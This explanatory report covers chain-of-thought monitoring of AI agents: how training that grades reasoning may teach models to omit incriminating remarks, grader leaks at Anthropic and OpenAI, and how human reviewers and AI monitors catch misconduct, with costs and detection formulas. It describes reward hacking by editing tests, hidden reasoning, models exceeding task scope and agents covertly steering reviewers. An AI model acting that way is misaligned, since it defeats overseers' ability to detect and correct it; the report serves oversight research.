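### Pressure from grading only the output

Korbak and colleagues warned that training can change a model's reasoning even when the grader never sees it. If a model learns to leave unflattering remarks out of its answers, it may start leaving them out of its reasoning too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this effect spillover and treats it as already observed. According to the review, spillover very plausibly harms monitorability more than the small amounts of direct grading that companies have accidentally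 allowed.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that this has happened at Anthropic. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. One reason may be that Claude models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply and sometimes think in the answer, where graders score it. Another may be the examples used before RL to teach a model to reason. If some of these show a model that has clearly worked something out without writing it down, the new model may learn to do the same.

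OpenAI has reached the more reassuring conclusion that, on average, RL at current frontier scale does not appear to reduce its own models' monitorability meaningfully. But in the two training runs it followed, for o3 and GPT-5.1, the chains of thought became shorter on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, and monitorability fell on those tasks. This did not require a grader to penalise anything. GPT-6 Astra's often very short chains of thought may have a similar cause, though OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol did not test for causes.

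Greenblatt expects that training against the chain of thought would mainly make a model less inclined to write its reasoning down, and would have little effect on its ability to reason without writing. If so, the remarks lost from the logs would be ones the model could have left out anyway, such as the billing agent's preference for the quicker route.

These losses may also pass from one model to the next. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the output of older ones, so a new model could learn by imitation to leave things out of its reasoning. The cause would be hard to trace because it wouldn't be in the new model's own RL.

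### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

In the same April report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

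Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had changed the model's reasoning significantly. It thought the exposure could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without text or to keep a secret. In one partly reassuring test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the exact wording was probably not carrying a hidden code. But a paraphrase can only preserve what the model wrote, so the test could not show whether training had removed some remarks. Anthropic's safety argument did not depend heavily on these remarks. The report says that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect whether the model is attempting something harmful.

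Redwood Research was troubled more by the repetition of the error than by the damage it did. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached its graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood thinks someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss an error in 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test in which a program changes only the chain of thought in many stored episodes and checks whether the score changes.

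Anthropic later found more leaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the company's August risk report, quotes the new estimates of how many training episodes had exposed reasoning.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

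The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Mowshowitz treats all of these estimates as lower bounds, since Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing it had closed almost all of them. He also writes that Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as measured by SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a secret side task. By his account, the company saw no evidence of greater unfaithfulness. If his paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic's view became much more pessimistic in four months.

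Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI then built a system to detect them, ran it on past training, and found that graders had read the chain of thought in some of its runs too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its investigation, in which it argued that the harm was probably small. Seeing the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability score had stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and its monitorability score did not change. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

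Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. But neither test could rule out that the grading had suppressed rare remarks. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those, the penalty would apply to 15 in a million of all attempts (1.5% × 0.1%; the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Average scores would barely change, and tests that look for hints or reward hacking would not detect the effect, but over a long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

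Even then, the reviewer expected the model to reveal an actual plan to do damage. The loss would mostly affect researchers looking for signs of bad goals before the model has acted on them.

It is important to know how little training it takes to remove a rare remark, but nobody has measured this. In several experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but thought rare admissions might respond to training at a very different rate, and asked OpenAI to test them directly.

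### When training on the reasoning might be worth it

In the table of invented scores, the penalty backfires because the agent can get the full reward only by tampering, which the penalty is meant to stop. The agent therefore gains by only appearing to satisfy the penalty. Many things that a developer might want from the reasoning don't create this conflict. For example, an agent penalised for switching between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought can write the same thought in English and fix the bug just as well, so it has no reason to leave anything out. Rewarding a model for checking its arithmetic may even help it reach the right answer. On this argument, developers can safely train on reasoning in some cases, but should first check whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the task.

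Anthropic applied the same logic to actions. After early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved in internal use, for instance by exceeding the scope of a task, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so the model could gain nothing by misbehaving more covertly.

A developer can't easily know that no conflict exists. It would have to know every way its tasks reward cheating, and finding them is one of the main reasons for reading the logs. Anthropic checks its training tasks for exploitable scoring in advance and says this did not catch every problem in time. A penalty that is harmless on 99 tasks may train a model to hide its cheating on the hundredth. The wording of the penalty also matters. A rule about language is fairly specific, whereas a grader that rewards "good reasoning" will probably give less credit to an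 agent that admits to cutting a corner.

Some developers may decide to accept less monitorable reasoning in order to use process supervision, in which graders score the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. Scoring the steps lets graders correct a bad method that happened to produce a good answer. The Frontier Model Forum allows this exception to its own advice, saying that future research may show process supervision to be the right choice despite the loss of monitorability. This would make most sense if the resulting models behaved so much better that the developer needed the monitor less. A lack of warnings from the monitor could not establish that, so the developer would need other evidence, such as the model's actions or internal states.

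Developers can also shape reasoning by fine-tuning a model on chains of thought that recall a written policy and apply it to the request, so that the model learns to consider the rules before it acts. This stage involves no penalty, and a monitor can check what the model writes about its rules. Results from Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models give this idea mixed support, since the models' excuses for harmful answers were easy to look for but their hacks on larger software projects were harder to catch.

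A commenter on Redwood's review of the OpenAI incident worried that examples of this sort teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, so it never writes the incriminating sentence. The commenter guessed that this makes little difference if the fine-tuning comes before RL. An experiment could test this by fine-tuning one of two copies of a model on the polished examples, giving both copies the same RL, and comparing how often each admits to a hack in its reasoning.

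### Keeping the reasoning from graders

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for RL training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only RL, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

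Under this rule, a grader cannot read the billing agent's reasoning, so it gives the hack full marks unless it can work out that the old test was right. Training then reinforces the hack, even though the log contains an admission. To compensate, the guidelines advise developers to have AI agents and people clean up the training data beforehand, and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a task. But the graders still have to recognise those attempts without the reasoning, and Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far fewer hacks under that condition.

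Developers who don't grade the reasoning also cannot reward sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues fear that RL on results could make the text drift away from readable English. If it does, these developers cannot correct the drift by rewarding clear writing.

Developers can still act on what the logs contain, as long as they keep the monitors' verdicts out of the training score. OpenAI recommends a live monitor that can alert someone on call and pause a training run automatically. Anthropic investigates the reward hacks that its monitors find and fixes the faulty task or score. For subtler problems, it builds a small evaluation that recreates the behaviour and uses it to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a source separate from both the evaluation and the original monitors and audits, which are kept for a final test. The monitors still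 put some indirect pressure on training, because Anthropic keeps making changes until they find less.

A model still learns from the monitor's verdicts if flagged attempts are thrown away and it trains only on the rest. Anthropic acknowledges an exception of this type in its own practice. Some of the fine-tuning data for Mythos Preview came from earlier models and had been screened by filters with access to the chain of thought.

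Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps to the rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI both trained models on exposed reasoning without noticing at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, which could reveal a large drop while there is still time to undo it. These evaluations would probably miss the loss of a remark that appears once in a thousand attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and suggests that they examine whether training practices undermine the reasoning as a signal of harmful behaviour. These evaluators could run Redwood's automatic test on the graders.

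## Studies of people reading the logs

When an AI monitor flags a log, someone has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. A human reviewer who reads only flagged logs can't find misconduct that the monitor missed, and may wrongly uphold or clear a flag.

In the first worked example, the monitor flagged 28 of 1,000 logs, of which 8 were bad and 20 were harmless. If a reviewer upholds the flags on 7 of the 8 bad logs and clears 18 of the 20 harmless ones, precision rises from 29% to 78% (7 of 9), and the company avoids investigating 18 harmless logs. But recall falls from 80% to 70%, because the reviewer has cleared a bad log that the monitor caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often people judge logs correctly, which researchers have only begun to measure.

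### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often don't know the correct verdict on a log, so they have two readers judge the same logs and count how often their verdicts match. This count can be high even when the readers flag different logs. For example, if two readers each flag 10 out of 100 logs and have no flagged logs in common, their verdicts still match on 80.

| | Second reader flags | Second reader clears | Total |
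|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First reader clears | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 logs. But two people who each flagged 10 logs at random would both flag about 1 (10% × 10%) and both clear about 81 (90% × 90%), so they would agree on 82 without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

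Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is important for logs because most are harmless, so two careless readers will agree on nearly all of them.

### Judging a security analysis

The AI jury that Li and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's security analyses. Labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. A member of the research team who knew security analysis assigned the human labels without seeing the jury's verdicts. To check whether the task was too unclear for anyone to judge, the researchers gave an independent expert exactly what the jury had, including the reference answer. The expert reached a definite verdict on 54 of the analyses.

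The two people agreed with each other moderately (κ = 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either of them was only about 0.15. The task was hard for people too. A kappa of 0.56 means that they disagreed on roughly 27% of the analyses, if the expert used each of the three possible verdicts about as often as the first labeller did.

The jury's verdicts compare with the first labeller's as follows.

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
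|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (16 analyses) | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Partly correct (12) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct (31) | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Of the 15 analyses the jury called incorrect, 4 (27%) actually were. Incorrect analyses made up the same share of the whole set (16 of 59), so a reviewer would have learned nothing from that verdict. A verdict of "correct" was more informative, since it was right 14 times out of 17. When Li and colleagues told the jury to quote evidence from the code for every condition that a vulnerability requires, it called almost nothing correct.

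One of the analyses shows what the jury lacked. In the programming language C, a null character (a byte with the value zero) marks the end of a text. A program measured a text with the function strlen and then reserved enough memory for two copies and one end marker. According to DeepSeek-14B's output, null characters inside the text would make strlen return too small a length, so the copies would overflow the reserved memory and an attacker could exploit the overflow.

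Suppose the text is "cat", then a null character, then "dog". The function strlen stops at the null character and returns 3, so the program reserves 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 bytes. But strcpy and strcat, which copy the text, stop at the same null character. They write only "cat" twice and an end marker, which takes exactly 7 bytes. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but both people rejected it. The claim about strlen is true and the rest sounds like many genuine vulnerability reports, so a reader has to know how strcpy and strcat behave to see that the overflow can't happen.

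These results probably make the jury look worse than it would on an ordinary sample, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the monitor got wrong. The three-way scale also lowered its score. When they counted only whether the jury could tell correct analyses from all others, it scored 66%, above the 53% baseline, but with so few cases the difference could be luck. A jury of models from three companies reached 71%, although one of the three gave a usable vote on only 15 of the 59 analyses. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and point out that this will create a problem for the human labels, because when a monitor may be better than the people who check it, their disagreement no longer shows that the monitor is wrong. Researchers would then need another test, such as running the supposed exploit to see if it works.

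### Judging whether the text admits an influence

People and monitors agree much more when the verdict depends only on the text. To check the monitor in their study of casual remarks and direct instructions, Duzan and Stickland had a person label 120 chains of thought without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The sample included 15 from each combination of the four tasks and two kinds of nudge, all from cases in which the model's behaviour had changed. Like the monitor, the person judged from the chain of thought whether the nudge had influenced the answer.

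| | Monitor sees influence | Monitor sees none |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees influence | 30 | 4 |
| Person sees none | 10 | 76 |

The person and the monitor agreed on 106 of the 120 cases, or 88.3%. The person saw influence in 34 cases and the monitor in 40, so chance agreement is (34 × 40 + 86 × 80) / 120² = 0.572, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.73. The two invented readers also agreed on 88% of their logs, but their kappa was only 0.33 because nearly all their agreement was on logs that almost anyone would clear.

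The result probably differs from Li and colleagues' mainly because the two tasks require different kinds of knowledge. A careful reader can tell from the log alone whether a model gives the airline's labour disputes as a reason, but rejecting the null-character analysis requires a fact about C that the log doesn't contain. Part of the gap also arises because Duzan and Stickland's readers chose between two verdicts instead of three, and because Li and colleagues' sample was full of the jury's mistakes.

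Both kinds of judgment can come up in the same job. If the billing agent writes "Changing the number in the test is much quicker," the monitor and the reviewer will probably both catch the problem. If it writes "The discount ended last month, so this test is out of date," someone has to know, or find out, whether the shop still offers the discount. A company would therefore gain little from having people recheck plain admissions after the monitor, and more from sending the second kind of log to someone who knows the billing system.

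The person missed most of the influences despite the high kappa. The model's behaviour had changed in all 120 cases, but the person saw influence in only 34. This isn't an estimate of human recall, because Duzan and Stickland deliberately included 80 cases that the monitor had missed. The person caught only 4 of those 80, and in most of the others the text apparently contained nothing for the person or the monitor to find. Duzan and Stickland found further support for this when they ran five versions of the monitor, with different models and prompts, on the everyday choices with casual remarks. Counting an influence as detected if any of the five versions flagged it raised the detection rate from 16% to only 27%.

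The person and the monitor disagreed mostly about cases where the model discussed the nudge in its chain of thought and then dismissed it. The monitor tended to count these as influence, while the person tended to accept that the model had decided on the merits. Duzan and Stickland consider these cases ambiguous and don't see them as a systematic fault in the monitor. The monitor may often have been right, because the model had changed its choice after seeing the nudge. Unless that change was a coincidence, the model was wrong to say the nudge didn't matter. If this person had been reviewing the monitor's flags, they would have cleared 10 of the 40, all in cases where the behaviour had changed.

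### Working out which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers through counterfactual measurements, checking what would have happened if a step had been different. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

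The researchers then looked only at questions on which the participants largely agreed about how the reasoning worked. The majority's answer was right 42% of the time. Any two reviewers could also agree and be wrong, so a high kappa between them is not evidence that they are right.

Almost any reader of the billing log would say that the agent edited the test because a real fix would have meant rewriting the code. A company that still has the model could check this impression with an experiment like Lanham and colleagues'. It would delete the remark about rewriting, rerun the agent, and count how often it still edits the test.

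Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value. Their result counts most against using logs as explanations. It matters less when a reviewer upholds a flag because the agent wrote "no need to mention the test", since that remark is alarming regardless of which earlier sentence led to it. But a reviewer who clears the log because the agent believed the discount had ended is assuming that this belief led to the edit, which is the kind of judgment the participants got wrong.

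### Deferring to the agent

Reviewers may also go along with an AI system that favours a particular decision. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin examined how AI agents shape experts' judgment calls in research in a 2026 trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that 86% of the time, people chose the option that the trial's researchers had covertly assigned their AI agent to favour. Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to doubt that human approval always amounts to a human decision.

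Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people picked the favoured option without an agent, so the number of minds the agents changed is unknown. If people choosing between two options would have picked the favoured one half the time anyway, the agent's influence would account for at least 36 of every 86 choices of that option. If they would have picked it 80% of the time, the minimum would be 6 of every 86.

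*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that did include a comparison group. In this randomised study, 233 people made hypothetical decisions about money or emotional conflicts with the help of an AI agent. Some got a neutral agent that aimed only to benefit them. Others got an agent with a hidden aim, or one that had a hidden aim and could also use established psychological tactics. The researchers found that people were significantly susceptible to the manipulation. Making hypothetical purchases is very different from reviewing logs, but the study makes it harder to explain the 86% as people choosing what they already wanted.

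How far this applies to logs depends on what the reviewer reads. Someone reading the raw trace of a flagged log would probably defer to the agent less often than people in the trial did. The trial participants had some reason to trust the agent because it was helping them make a decision, while the reviewer is judging the agent and already has the flag as a reason for suspicion. The agent also usually isn't addressing the reviewer and can't answer the reviewer's doubts.

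But the reviewer may instead read another AI system's summary and its opinion on whether the flag is justified. That is much closer to the trial, because the reviewer has a recommendation to accept or reject and may not have time to check it. A tired person might also accept a model's argument that its behaviour was allowed, as the small monitors in Howe and Carroll's experiment did. Researchers could measure the effect by giving reviewers the same flagged logs with randomly assigned recommendations to uphold or clear each flag. If reviewers clear 20% of the bad logs when the recommendation is to uphold and 60% when it is to clear, the recommendation is affecting 40% of the verdicts on those logs.

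### Long logs and tired readers

The readers in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Duzan and Stickland judged one answer at a time. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions over several hours, and the person supervising it often has other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Watching the agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but they often cannot keep up. The paper also argues that human oversight is meaningful only if people can see independently what the agent is doing, whereas developers build agents that control how their own processing is presented. A chain of thought has this weakness because the agent under review wrote it. A record of the agent's actions is a partial remedy, because the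 software that runs the agent can log them itself.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners, who varied in when and how closely they followed their agents. Some chose not to use the displayed reasoning, and interviewees tended to step back as they became more confident in an agent. One said that following it too closely changed the job from "a user benefiting from AI" to "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. If reviewers behave the same way, they will read least carefully, and most easily miss a rare bad log, when an agent has done well for a long time. However, the interviews rely on people's accounts of their own habits, so they can't measure how many errors the interviewees missed.

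Some of the difficulty comes from the standards people apply. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of agents that operate a computer. The users had to deal with assumptions built into the agent's work, and their criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed along the way. Information about the agent's process was important to them but had shortcomings. A reviewer looking for test-tampering could have similar trouble. After twenty logs, the reviewer may decide that changing an expected value is acceptable if the agent tells the user, but may already have flagged several such edits. Two conscientious reviewers could get a low kappa because they settled on different rules.

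*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, presented at a conference in May 2026, is more encouraging. It reports a user study in which people effectively supervised the plans of several cooperating agents by inspecting and correcting the intermediate reasoning, instead of checking only the final output. Whether this was worthwhile depended on trade-offs between effort, control and risk. These people were improving a plan they wanted to succeed, so they had a reason to think about every step. Someone searching for misconduct may read hundreds of harmless logs before reaching a bad one, and reading the next one carefully will usually seem like wasted effort.

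Better tools can reduce that effort. *An Interface for Observing and Steering Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) introduces AgentGUI, a program that displays the work of different agents in one interface, and reports that users understood complex sequences of actions 38% faster with it. Understanding logs faster would help with fatigue, but it wouldn't necessarily help people notice more of the problems in them.

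Few published studies seem to have tested trained reviewers on long agent logs when the researchers knew which logs were bad, and AI companies have not published such tests of their own reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests its officers in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live airport X-ray screens and recording how often they notice. Such tests plausibly overstate how well people do on an ordinary day, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

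A small test would also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted logs, the best estimate of recall is 80%, but the true figure could easily be from about 58% to 92%. The planted logs would have to include cases like the null-character analysis as well as open admissions, since a reviewer who catches every admission may still accept a plausible technical error. Some should also come with a summary that makes them look harmless.

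## Calculating the cost of human and AI review

A reviewer who earns $60 an hour would cost about $63 to read a log of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words, while a model can read it for a few cents. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so the log would take them 63 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute and would need between 50 and 86 minutes. Brysbaert cites a review which found that reading at more than 1,000 words a minute is impossible without a severe loss of understanding, and even a speed-reader at 1,000 words a minute would cost $15.

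Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reading the log therefore costs $0.04, and writing a 1,000-token verdict costs another $0.01. The costs for other models, calculated the same way from list prices, are as follows.

| Reader | One log | One million logs |
|---|---|---|
| Person at $60 an hour | $63 | $63 million |
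| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.05 | $50,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, when the company can wait for the results | $0.025 | $25,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0025 | $2,500 |

These figures leave a lot out. The reading speed is for ordinary prose, and a log full of code and error messages probably takes longer to read. A security specialist may cost $150 an hour, and many reviewers will reread a log at least once. On the AI side, a monitor that writes 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000 costs $0.09 per log. Someone also has to build and maintain the monitor. If the company monitors a million logs a year, an engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds $0.20 to each log, four times the original price of the AI's reading. Together, these bring the cost of AI review to about $0.29 a log, and a person still costs some 200 times as much.

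Neither price includes investigating the flags. For the billing log, a reviewer might spend an hour just finding out whether the shop still offers the discount.

### When bad logs are rare

Suppose 100 of the million logs are bad, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the bad logs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%, even though it misclassifies only a small share of either kind of log.

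People now read 50 of these flags, chosen at random. This number is realistic, since Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. On average, 4.1 of the 50 are bad. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those, they confirm 3.3 of the original 100.

Having people read all 1,090 flagged logs would cost about $69,000, more than the $50,000 cost of having Sonnet read all one million, but the reviewers would confirm 72 bad logs. Including the cost of the monitor, each confirmed bad log costs about $16,000 when people read 50 flagged logs and about $1,600 when they read all of them. A company that has already paid for the monitor therefore wastes most of that money if its reviewers read only a few of the flagged logs. Without a monitor, having people read random logs would cost about $790,000 for each bad one they recognised.

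Rarity also makes it hard to find out what the monitor missed. The 10 bad logs it missed are among almost a million unflagged logs, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of these, at a cost of $6.3 million, to find one. Sampling unflagged logs is a sensible way to check for common misconduct, but it is impractical at this rate. The company would instead have to plant bad logs to test how many the monitor misses.

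The assumed false positive rate may be optimistic. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports that a monitor built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 error-free chains of reasoning (1.04%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%. The monitor was also looking for faulty reasoning, not misconduct. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless logs without any false flags.

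### What would raise the number

Improving the monitor's recall hardly helps here. The table shows how several changes affect the figure of 3.3 confirmed logs, assuming people still read 50 flagged logs and recognise 80% of the bad ones.

| Change | Flags that people could read | Bad logs among the 50 they read | Bad logs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Monitor recall of 100% | 1,100 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
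| False positive rate of 1.04% | 10,489 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 190 | 24 | 19 |
| Second monitor that keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones | 181 | 22 | 18 |
| Most reliable kind of flag first | 1,090 | 21 | 17 |

The second monitor is good value because it reads only the flagged logs. Even Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $220 for all 1,090 flagged logs. But this assumes the second monitor can tell false flags from true ones. If it resembles the original monitor and repeats half its false alarms, people confirm fewer than 6 bad logs.

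For the last row, imagine that 140 of the flags quote an apparent admission, such as "no need to mention the test", and that 60 of these logs are bad. The other 950 flags are based on an odd action, and 30 of those logs are bad. Reviewers who read only the first group find far more bad logs per log read. Differences this large occur in other fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. An adjudication panel found that 3% of the general criticisms by leading systems were false, but 30% of the mathematical ones were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

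If reviewers rank the logs and read only those with apparent admissions, they will never confirm any of the 30 bad logs without one, however many weeks they continue. They could use 10 of their 50 readings on logs without apparent admissions, which would lower the expected total of confirmed bad logs from 17 to 14 but give them some chance of finding those 30.

A company can also rank flags by the monitor's score, if the score separates good cases from bad. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using agents that answered questions about patients' records and stated their confidence so that a clinician could take over the less certain cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach a combined accuracy of 76% with the clinician, GPT-5.4 had to hand over 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet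 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The end-to-end formula

The share of all bad logs that people eventually confirm is

detection = coverage × monitor recall × chance of escalation × human recall

Coverage is the share of bad logs that the monitor reads. The chance of escalation is the probability that a person reads a bad log once the monitor has flagged it. In the example, detection is 1 × 0.90 × 0.046 × 0.80 = 0.033.

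Detection can't exceed the smallest factor, so that is usually the best one to improve. Perfect monitor recall would raise detection by a ninth and perfect human recall would raise it by a quarter, but reading every flag would multiply it by almost 22. Once people read every flag, human recall becomes the smallest factor. If the company kept logs for only 2% of its agents' work, coverage would be the smallest factor and detection couldn't exceed 2%.

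The false positive rate does not appear in the formula, but it affects the chance of escalation. When people choose flags at random,

chance of escalation = flags that people read / flags that the monitor raises

A lower threshold can therefore reduce detection. If it raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the monitor raises about 5,100 flags, and reviewers who read 50 of them confirm an average of 0.7 bad logs instead of 3.3. Reviewers who start with the highest scores avoid this problem, because the extra flags have the lowest scores and are read last.

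Human recall does more damage when a company has to meet a fixed standard. Suppose an agent is right in 75% of cases and the company needs 78%. If reviewers get 90% of the cases they take over right, they must take over 20% of them:

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.78

If reviewers get only 80% of cases right, they must take over 60% of them. Chatrath and colleagues found a similar effect with 16 agents and 31 reliability targets, though they assumed the clinicians' accuracy rather than measuring it. When they lowered the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At 80%, clinicians had to review every case in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target, so the agent saved them no reviews. These results concern business agents whose answers people correct, not chains of thought that people search for misconduct. The effect is simpler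 for logs, where reviewers with 80% recall have to read an eighth more flags than reviewers with 90% recall to confirm the same number of bad logs.

### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the monitor's average recall by the reviewers' can give the wrong total. For example, 50 of the 100 bad logs might contain an open admission and the other 50 a plausible excuse. If the monitor and the reviewers each catch all of the open admissions and 20% of the excuses, each has an average recall of 60%. Multiplying these averages gives 36 confirmed bad logs. If people read every log the monitor flags, they actually confirm 52, which includes all 50 open admissions but only 2 of the excuses. The formula gives the right total only if the company measures human recall on the logs that the monitor flags, where it is 87%. Even then, the total doesn't show that 48 of the 50 logs with plausible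 excuses were missed.

Human recall also depends on how long people read, and the monitor's precision affects how long it is worth reading. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of this for people who check AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Let q be the chance that there is an error, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it, both in minutes of work. The best time to spend is

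V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

When q is below q†, checking costs more than it saves.

For flagged logs, suppose κ is 30 minutes, c is 10 hours and R is 10 minutes. At the original precision of about 8%, a reviewer should read each log for about 15 minutes and will find only 38% of the bad ones. With the lower false positive rate from the table, precision rises to 47%, so the reviewer should read for 67 minutes and will find 89%. Fewer false flags would then raise both human recall and the chance of escalation. If missing a bad log costs 100 hours instead of 10, reading for 84 minutes is worthwhile even at the original precision. The model assumes that the reader knows q and searches steadily, which tired people may not do.

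A reader who is wrong about q may barely search. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs with nine figures each, looking up one figure at a time. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the prompt stated this rate, the model missed no errors. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model checked seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Telling the model to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 trials, it called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

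This was a small experiment by one author with one AI reviewer, whose prompt included the costs of checking and of mistakes. Still, it suggests that if a company tells its second monitor or its staff that an agent has an excellent record, they may check less. Any estimate of their recall made before they were told would then be too high.

### Review before or after the action

A company can hold an action until someone has reviewed it, or let the agent continue and read the log later. Holding the action can prevent damage, but it costs more and delays harmless work.

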